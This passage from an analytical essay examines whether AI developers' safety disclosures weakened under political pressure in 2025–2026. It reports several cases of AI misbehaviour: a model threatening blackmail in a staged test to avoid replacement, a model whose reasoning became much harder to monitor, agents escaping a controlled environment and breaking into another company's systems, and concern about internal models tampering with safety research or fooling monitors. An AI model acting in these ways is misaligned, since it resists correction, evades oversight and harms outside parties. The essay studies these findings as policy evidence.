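Reports that companies wrote scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because a company can include facts it has never published elsewhere. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably accounts for some of the decline in their scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to write a report, and 30% did in 2025. The refusals are a small sign of reluctance. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said such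 transparency was not appropriate for a company selling to businesses.

| Company and model scored in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Risk indicators met in 2025, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | – | 64 | 95 | 5 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 36 | 51 | 46 | 3 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 40 | 47 | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 12 | 41 | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 48 | 49 | 35 | 3 |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 |
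| Mistral (Medium 3) | – | 55 | 18 | 0 |
| xAI (Grok 3) | – | – | 14 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues also identified questions that companies had answered in 2024 but stopped answering in 2025. OpenAI no longer named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta still gave the type of chips it trained on, but not the number. In its card for GPT-4, OpenAI had described how reviewers and automated systems caught users who broke its rules, and how it warned, suspended or banned them. In the card for o3, it said much less about this, mainly that the model could refuse to generate some images. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful request that Llama 2 should refuse, but published no such list for Llama 4.

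Few of these cuts concern dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how customers use their models. They also still disclosed more about capabilities than about risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests alongside the model. Only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk; Google, Meta and xAI did not.

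Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all five received between 31 and 46. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. This resembles what one would expect if officials were indifferent, with companies settling near a tolerable minimum. One would also expect it if customers, investors and journalists were indifferent instead.

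The type of customer seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risk, so they have a reason to ask about it.

### The cards of 2026

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) traces how the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered this one safety subject up to October 2026. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working through a problem, before it answers. Developers and outside evaluators read this text, usually with the help of another model, to catch bad intentions before the model acts on them. This works only if the text is legible, reflects the model's real reasoning, and gives a monitor more information than the model's actions alone.

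In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It also said that Astra could do far more without writing out its reasoning, and was much better than its predecessors at controlling what it wrote. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remained legible and showed no spontaneous attempt at concealment. Anthropic reported a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to control its reasoning text when given the best-performing prompt.

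Davies and Bearman proposed five measures that every developer should report: outsiders' access to the raw reasoning and relevant design details, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much it helps to read the reasoning. None of the three developers reported all five, but each measure had been reported by at least one of them. OpenAI was the first to report the last measure for an ordinary release, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and kept it in the cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra.

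The developers define and test these things differently, so the published figures can't be used to rank one company's model against another's. Outsiders also can't rerun most of the tests. The most important gap is in what OpenAI has published about Astra's design. Press reports suggested that Astra passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it reason more without writing anything down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, although it would help explain the result the company disclosed.

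Meta's reporting changed more than any other developer's between 2025 and 2026. It published no technical report for Llama 4, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark with a document that Samadi calls the most expansive of the single documents compared. Meta reported that the model's chemistry and biology abilities had probably reached the company's own high-risk category before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to a level it accepted.

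Google moved in the opposite direction on format, though not clearly on content. It split the safety evidence for Gemini 3 Pro between a short model card, a separate report on dangerous capabilities and a supplement on methods. The card states that the model reached none of Google's critical levels, but readers need the dangerous capabilities report to find out how Google defines those levels.

| Model and release | Safety document | Least favourable result |
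|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) | System card three months later | Medium risk overall, because of its ability to persuade |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Model card about three weeks later | Might soon reach a critical level in cyberattacks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) | None | None published |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | 124-page card at release | Weapons-related threshold not ruled out; blackmail in a staged test |
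| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | Short card, capability report and supplement | No critical level reached |
| Muse Spark (Meta, April 2026) | One long report | Probably high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | System card | Reasoning much harder to monitor |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, September 2026) | Safety and security report | Reasoning harder to monitor than in past models |

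The table cannot show how candid the developers were, because newer models may have more problems to find. Astra's card has a worse monitoring result than its predecessors' cards because Astra is harder to monitor. Still, OpenAI and Google could have left the subject out.

The cards contain less about what companies do with their models before release, or instead of releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as writing training code or checking other models. A model with that kind of access could tamper with safety research or with the training of its successor. Companies have disclosed a few details. OpenAI has mentioned using its Codex coding agent to debug a training run, and Anthropic has mentioned that staff used its Mythos model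 widely during the later stages of the model's development. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers also report how long such models work without human direction, what share of the changes to training code a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors.

### Anthropic's new policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the danger of its models to the safeguards it must apply. According to Anthropic's page on the policy (2026), the new version relies on published roadmaps for safety work and on Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and how the company is managing them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would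 not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The company thus promised to tell the public more while loosening its commitment to restrain itself. The two changes may be connected. Under the old pledge, a bad enough test result could require Anthropic to stop work. Without the pledge, a bad result has milder consequences for the company, so it can publish one more easily. Dropping the pledge also makes publication less useful, because readers who learn of a danger can no longer expect the company to stop work in response.

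Outsiders have checked at least part of the new reports. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August 2026 report. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Other companies loosened their commitments too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, gave no company more than a C+ in its AI Safety Index. Its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A grade for keeping commitments doesn't measure disclosure, and Anthropic disclosed more while weakening its commitments.

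### Other reasons to publish less

Competition is the reason companies give most often. When Wan and colleagues asked for undisclosed facts, Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google said that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models, and that details of its training data could help someone poison that data. These answers are not conclusive, because a company afraid of officials would be unlikely to admit it in a report to academics. But they match what the companies withheld, since information about training data and computing power is more useful to a rival than to a hostile politician.

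Security is a good reason for leaving out some details, but companies may use it too broadly. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which both cited security when declining to answer other questions.

Time and money explain less than one might expect. Writing a card takes staff away from the next release, and developers now release models every few weeks. Yet between the spring and autumn of 2026, OpenAI published cards for at least GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.6 and Astra, and Anthropic published them for two generations of its largest models and for two smaller ones. Faster releases have evidently not stopped either company from writing cards, though they may well reduce the time available for testing each model. IBM met all the risk indicators, although its models are far smaller than those of the leading developers.

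Fear of lawsuits is a more plausible reason for companies to withhold information, especially bad news. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because they help sales, while publishing risks could make companies more liable to customers harmed by the model. Copyright lawsuits give companies a similar reason to hide what they trained on.

Training data is also a useful test, because the European Union requires developers to publish a summary of it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Four of the five summaries it reviewed from other developers passed, including some by small open-source teams. So the largest companies could have complied, but they did not publish what officials had explicitly asked for. The paper attributes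 the industry's growing secrecy about data to competition and liability. Penalties for breaking the European rules did not begin until August 2, 2026, so in the terms of the earlier model, the penalty for silence in March was still close to zero.

Some staff accounts suggest that concern for reputation also discourages disclosure. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, reports that a former OpenAI policy researcher found it much harder to publish work on a problem without also offering a solution. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, met resistance to research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who still worked there, said that most such research was published and that he felt no pressure, but that he might not be typical. The essay also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.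 Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than its rivals.

None of these people mentioned fear of the government. The accounts are few, and they mostly concern research papers, which a company may hold back for reasons that don't apply to a system card. The essay expresses confidence that companies keep some safety research private but much less confidence about why, and says that lack of time and the effort of writing up probably explain most of it. It also suggests that expecting stricter regulation could increase secrecy, because a company that has found a good safety technique may keep it private in the hope of being the first to comply when new rules arrive.

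Charnock and colleagues name official scrutiny as a drawback of disclosure, since a developer that reports letting models work for long periods with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention. Summaries can hide trade secrets, but they can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what a company is doing. The paper reasons from incentives and gives no evidence that any company has withheld information for this reason. Its argument also concerns regulators who might have good cause to object, not officials who attack a company for raising the alarm.

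### How the dates fit official reactions

Within about three months of Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order in January 2025, Google had published a card late, OpenAI had released a model without one, and Meta had released a model without a technical report. Grok 4's late card came within seven months of the repeal. None of these can have been a response to David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic, which came in October 2025. The decline in the Transparency Index cannot have been a response to it either, because the companies chose which models to submit in May 2025 and the researchers finished their exchanges with them in September.

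The dates allow a weaker version of the claim, that developers relaxed once they saw that the new administration wanted these reports less than the old one had. However, the repeal did not affect the promise to publish. The administration also sent mixed signals. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher who had called transparency the key to making AI go well, joined the White House as an adviser in 2025 and later became the main author of its AI Action Plan.

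Differences between companies are also evidence against a single cause in Washington. Mistral, a French company, had the largest fall in the Index, partly because it switched from an openly downloadable model to a closed one. Among American companies under the same administration, Meta lost 29 points and Anthropic 5, while IBM gained 31. Wan and colleagues conclude from this kind of variation that a company's own choices matter more than pressures on the whole industry. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a change in the political climate could lower every company's score by a few points and still leave large gaps between them. The variation does mean that any such effect was small compared with the effects of business model and company policy.

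Evidence from after October 2025 is harder to interpret. Developers' documents became fuller in some respects, but a California law, SB 53, has made part of this reporting compulsory since January 2026. It also requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk report or framework published in 2026, including Anthropic's February policy, may therefore reflect legal advice as much as candour.

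Results on chain-of-thought monitoring are better evidence of what companies choose to disclose, because Davies and Bearman found that reporting them was still voluntary in October 2026. They are also closely related to the misalignment findings that we would expect a nervous company to drop first. OpenAI published a very bad result of this kind for Astra and drew criticism. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, pressed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's claims about the model and called for an assessment of its risks. Within weeks, Google published a milder version of the same finding about Argon. Publishing the Astra result exposed OpenAI to criticism but did not stop it from releasing the model.

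## Accusations of fear-mongering, official silence, and what developers published next

The best-known accusations of fear-mongering were aimed at Anthropic, so a chilling effect should show first in what Anthropic published afterwards. Most of these accusations were about essays, forecasts and lobbying, and few were about test results. An executive can write fewer alarming essays while the company's system cards stay as frank as before, and the public loses much less from that than it would if the company withheld test results.

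### After the blackmail test

Anthropic published its blackmail finding with the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), testers put the model in a fictional company and let it learn from emails that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. They also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most of these scenarios the model threatened to reveal the affair. The headlines were lurid, and a follow-up article by Fortune (2025) quoted some that used the phrases "will scheme" and "ability to deceive" about the model.

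White House staff were angry with Anthropic that month, but apparently for other reasons. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), published a week after the card, describes their complaints. Anthropic was lobbying against a federal bill to stop states regulating AI, and one of its advisers opposed a deal to send American chips to the Gulf states. The company had also hired several former Biden officials, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The article doesn't mention the blackmail test. Because it relies on anonymous sources, it can't prove that nobody in the White House minded the test, but it would probably have mentioned the test if staff had been very bothered by it.

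Congress did discuss the blackmail finding on June 25, 2025, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, appeared before a House committee on competition with China. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) argues that the United States can win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning will not be enough without getting safety right. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about the finding. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Clark tried to reassure him by pointing to safety testing and the publication of such research, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

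Other members raised objections that Anthropic would soon hear put more rudely. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), Representative Johnson said that the hearing had probably scared many of his colleagues, then asked whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark compared safety to airbags and seat belts, which had made the car market bigger. Representative Hinson asked how Anthropic managed potential conflicts of interest, given that members of its team had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

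The blackmail finding did draw a question at a hearing, so officials were not silent, but such a question neither helps nor hurts a company much. The response to Amodei's main request is a better example of indifference. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO: GOP AI regulation proposal 'too blunt'* reported that he wanted the White House and Congress to create a national transparency standard requiring every developer to publish its testing policies and its plans for reducing risk. Anthropic was already doing this by choice, and the standard would have required its rivals to do the same. By October 2025 Congress had not acted on the request. The administration did include safety testing in its AI Action Plan that summer, and Anthropic welcomed this while repeating that transparency standards were still missing.

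Anthropic adopted stricter biological safeguards for the same model as a precaution. Official silence about them would be harder to interpret, because CAISI tests models out of public view and officials could have reviewed the biology results in detail without anyone outside knowing.

Anthropic kept publishing unwelcome results over these months. It ran blackmail-style tests on several leading models in a study of what it called agentic misalignment. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. Anthropic showed no sign of disclosing less, but four months is too short to detect the slow decline that indifference should produce.

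### The "regulatory capture" dispute

In October 2025 Clark published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark 2025, *Import AI 431*). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that they really are creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was deeply afraid. He mentioned the Sonnet 4.5 card in one passage, as evidence for the metaphor. Near the end he told the public to demand information from companies like his, and said people worried about misaligned AI should "force us to publish details on this".

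David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, answered the next day on X. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Neither charge contradicts anything in a system card. His post came about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, the state's transparency law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the law publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

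Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Sacks's theory is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would shut out startups and open-source models. The theory has some merit, because large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. Anthropic had also already published a safety policy, so a law requiring one cost it less than it cost a competitor starting from nothing. The administration also worried that a patchwork of state laws would slow the industry. Albergotti counted 600 state bills in 2024, about 100 of which became law.

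A week later, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, an exemption Anthropic had proposed in an early form, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This answers the claim about startups fairly well, but it doesn't address large rivals, since a law that binds only the biggest developers can still favour those that already comply. However, a law that really protected incumbents should have attracted support from other incumbents, and OpenAI said only after SB 53 had passed that it could "live with it".

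Most of Amodei's statement was about how much Anthropic and the administration agreed. He mentioned a $200 million defence contract, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan, and remarks by Vice President JD Vance that he called wise. He brought up system cards only to show progress on political neutrality, but he promised that the company would go on being "honest and straightforward" about risk. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and also stressed the company's close alignment with the administration. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had come to Anthropic's defence.

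In November 2025, a month after the accusation, Anthropic still disclosed that attackers had manipulated its Claude tools to automate much of a cyber-espionage campaign. The Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) identified the attackers as state-sponsored Chinese hackers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) invited Amodei to testify and credited Anthropic with a central role in detecting and disrupting the campaign. This reaction was about as friendly as a developer could expect after disclosing a dangerous finding. But the disclosure is weak evidence of courage, because an administration preoccupied with China would especially welcome a report of Chinese spying.

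Anthropic's public appearances that winter had the same theme. In Chhabra (2025), *Statement for the Record*, its head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee on China's challenge to American AI. Two days later Amodei met administration officials and senators, and Jones (2025), *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that he seemed to be emphasizing American leadership. If the company was softening its language for Washington, it had started before Sacks attacked it. Clark had opened his testimony in June, four months before the attack, with the race against China. Mowshowitz complained that summer that Clark was holding back in front of Congress, although Mowshowitz was inferring that Anthropic knew of worse things than it said.

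Anthropic introduced risk reports in February 2026 and continued to include misalignment findings in its system cards that year, which is better evidence on candour. The Pentagon and export measures against the company in 2026 make this period harder to interpret, but because they added to the pressure on Anthropic, its continued publication is stronger evidence.

Anthropic's rivals also kept publishing. OpenAI's system cards became more candid about monitoring, and Meta published a very detailed technical report for Muse Spark after publishing none for Llama 4. The clearest chilling effect in this period was on politicians. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in March that Republican lawmakers in several states wanted to pass AI safety bills but held back for fear of angering the White House. As members of the president's party, these lawmakers have far more to lose from his displeasure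 than a company with fast-growing sales does. A small developer that depended on federal contracts might behave more like them than like Anthropic.

### Sacks on the blackmail study

In 2026 Sacks, who by then had left his White House post and was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, criticized the blackmail research on television. Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him as saying that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". He argued that the scenario left blackmail as the only logical outcome, so the model was following a kind of instruction rather than scheming. He added that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test, and he called the study irresponsible.

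The methodological complaint is fair. Readers of a headline would not guess that the company, the emails and the affair were all invented, or that testers had nudged the model to think about its future. If it took 200 attempts to produce the behaviour, the study shows that the model can blackmail someone but gives very little evidence of how often it would. Safety researchers would answer that this is the purpose of a stress test, as it is when an engineer loads a bridge until it breaks. But the researchers and the executives who quote them need to make clear whether the study tested if the behaviour was possible or how often it would occur.

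Sacks's point about the real world has held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They went far outside their permitted scope without anyone designing a scenario to elicit that behavior, though they did not commit blackmail.

This kind of criticism could discourage disclosure more than an insult would. A critic can usually count the prompt revisions only if the researchers report them, so a company could avoid the charge by describing its methods less fully. A shorter methods section is therefore the change to look for after such an attack. It is not clear whether Anthropic shortened its methods sections, but it did not drop the subject of misalignment, which had its own section in the August 2026 risk report.

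### The "hoax" posts

The argument over messaging resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, blamed Amodei for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had helped turn communities against data centres. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Sacks warned that a federal AI regulator would make models queue for approval, like drivers at a licensing office, while China's developers faced no such wait. Amodei, who rarely posts on X, wrote a long defence there. He attributed the public's hostility to "a crisis of trust" that no marketing campaign would fix, and thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

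Trump's position varied. According to The Next Web, he said in August that he wanted guardrails on AI but warned that too much action could hold back American firms. Over the weekend of September 12, shortly after former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly warned that AI could lead to human extinction, Amodei called for developers to slow the pace of frontier AI together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

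On Monday, September 14, Trump published several posts about AI. In the longest, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another, shown in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also reminded AI companies of the government's criminal and regulatory power over them and told "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

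Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder version the next day. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports his explanation that the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. On that reading, Trump was rejecting a forecast that many AI researchers also reject, not denying that a particular model had failed a particular test. But his threat to leakers, whom he grouped with traitors, still gives employees a reason to keep quiet even if their employer keeps publishing.

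Trump also asked why the leaders of an industry would seek regulation that could bankrupt them, a good question that Stan (2026) put at the centre of *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* quotes a post in which Sacks told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to slow down by themselves, without asking to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". He suspected that they wanted an approval process that would displace product liability, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their models would expose them to enormous lawsuits.

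Trump assumed that the rules would ruin the companies, whereas Sacks assumed that the companies would profit from them. Sacks's argument is the more serious. A company with government approval for its model might well have a better defence in court, and an agreement among competitors to slow down would normally raise antitrust concerns. His advice to slow down alone is harder to accept, because a developer that does so loses ground to competitors that don't, which is why Amodei proposed coordination. Trump also had a financial interest. The New Republic reported that he had spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies with AI projects.

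Other Republicans were more receptive. Bloomberg's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that Jim Banks urged the administration in June to consider the risk of self-improving AI when testing new models. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks while Trump was posting. A developer deciding what to publish in September 2026 therefore faced a hostile president but also senators who wanted the information.

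In the weeks after the posts, OpenAI publicly announced that it had paused training of its most advanced models, and Google disclosed when it released Gemini 4 Argon that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. By the end of the month Amodei had dined with Trump, and on September 29 he and other chief executives agreed to a statement of safety principles at the White House, where Trump praised Amodei.

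That day, other executives pressed Amodei to tone down his warnings. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others asking Amodei in private why he spoke in such extreme terms about the abilities and risks of AI models. He told them it was important to be truthful with the public and not play down the risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had helped shape the principles, argued that applying them across the industry was the best answer to Amodei's worries.

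Meta is not an example of a company that officials frightened into silence. It had moved closer to the White House early in Trump's second term, when it settled his lawsuit over his suspended accounts and ended its fact-checking programme. Its executives gave fewer warnings than Anthropic's, but its report on Muse Spark still contained bad news.

### "Please shut up"

By late October the complaint had spread well beyond Trump and Sacks. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House advisers, including some who favour AI, wanted the industry's leaders to stop talking and build their products safely. Lawmakers told her that executives alternate between promising prosperity and predicting catastrophe, sometimes in the same appearance, and that this makes an angry public angrier. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the executives were hopeless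 at explaining the technology's value. Earlier that month Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had complained in a letter to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

An official who hears from the same person, in the same hour, that AI may cure cancer and may kill everyone gets little help in deciding what to require of a testing laboratory. Anthropic added to the confusion that month by proposing a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step it had broadly opposed. A senior member of its policy staff then backed away from parts of the proposal. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them. That position is consistent, but a headline can easily omit the condition.

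Democrats used the warnings differently. Senator Chris Murphy saw the industry's political spending and data centres as campaign issues, and Representative Ro Khanna attacked Altman for saying, as Khanna put it, that the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI. An executive who is frank about trade-offs can therefore be attacked by the opposition as well as annoy the government.

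Almost everything on this list is about speeches, letters, posts and bills. Curi found no official asking for shorter system cards or fewer tests. In the sharpest grievance, administration officials were annoyed that Anthropic had told them late about safety incidents involving government websites, and one accused the company of "hiding the ball". Officials apparently want executives to say less in public and tell the government more, sooner. If developers complied, the government would know more about the dangers of AI and the public would know less. An outsider who could see only the published documents would call that a chilling effect.

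Curi's report is too recent to have had a visible effect on any company's cards.

### Whether danger is a selling point

Anthropic's critics say it kept warning through all this because the warnings are good for business. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told the Daily Sabah in June 2026 that talk of a slowdown sounded to him like "pre-IPO marketing" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). The newspaper noted that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had made arguments similar to Sacks's. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says the companies are building "a wall or a moat". He argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that they present themselves as the safest bet for investors, which makes it harder for smaller competitors to grow.

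Some critics who take AI risk seriously are just as suspicious. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he feared companies would lose control of their models, and he worries that the companies' warnings weaken the political will to act.

The dates give this theory some support. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary papers for an IPO, and in the same weeks both published warnings about AI that designs its own successors. Two years of alarming publicity did not drive customers away either. Amodei put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $7 billion in October 2025, and Kahn's newsletter put it at $65 billion in August 2026. In the earlier model's notation, the gain $g$ from an alarming disclosure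 could easily exceed whatever cost $c$ the White House imposed.

The revenue figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Kahn's newsletter attributed the growth partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, and a company with the best coding tool would probably have grown as fast if its chief executive had been optimistic about AI. Clark's comparison with airbags supports only the narrower claim that customers pay for safety, since carmakers advertise airbags rather than crashes. Alarm also hurts developers, because public hostility to AI makes it harder to build the data centres they all need. In September, Altman postponed OpenAI's IPO until 2027, citing safety. That would be odd if the warnings were meant to promote the IPO, though the company may have had several reasons for the delay and announced the one that sounded best.

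Telling the theories apart requires knowing what each predicts. The third possibility is that companies warned more because their models became more dangerous.

| | If hostility discourages disclosure | If danger sells | If models are becoming more dangerous | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from the accused company | Fall after an attack | Hold steady or rise, since an attack is publicity | Rise with each stronger model | Rose in 2026 |
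| Timing | Drops follow attacks | Peaks before companies raise money | Peaks follow incidents and new models | Peaks in June and September 2026, near both |
| Misalignment findings | Disappear first | Scarce from the start | More frequent and worse | Continued, and became worse |
| Rivals with no shares to sell | Become quieter | Have less reason to warn | Publish bad results as well | Meta's executives resisted alarm; Meta and Google published bad results |

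Of the three theories, a simple chilling effect fits the evidence here worst. The other two are hard to tell apart because the IPO filings, the Hugging Face attack and stronger models all came within about three months in the summer of 2026.

The last row is the most useful for testing the commercial theory. Meta and Google were already publicly traded and had no IPO to promote, yet both published unfavourable results about their newest models in 2026. No law required Google to publish its result on monitoring Argon. The commercial theory explains the essays and interviews fairly well, since they come mostly from companies that were raising money. It is a poor explanation for the misalignment sections of system cards, which officials have mostly left alone.

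## Federal sanctions against Anthropic in 2026, and what the court record shows

The accusations of fear-mongering did Anthropic little measurable harm. In 2026 the government went further and imposed two sanctions. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led it to switch off two of its models. Anthropic fought the designation in court, and the lawsuits revealed emails, memos and sworn statements that show why officials acted.

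### The dispute over military uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for Pentagon work barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically. The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a security problem. While they were in place, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

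In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic's training and testing had led it to believe that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also wrote that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI made possible. Amodei was disclosing risks to a customer, but he was also using them to justify a condition on the sale.

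Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 and gave an interview to the New York Times in February. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, he called the company's concerns understandable but said that many other vendors had never raised them. Another vendor could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon prefers companies that don't bring up their models' limits, though Hegseth may have meant only that he wanted a supplier without conditions.

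Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely, and that Anthropic could not agree in good conscience. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. His department's formal letter was dated March 3.

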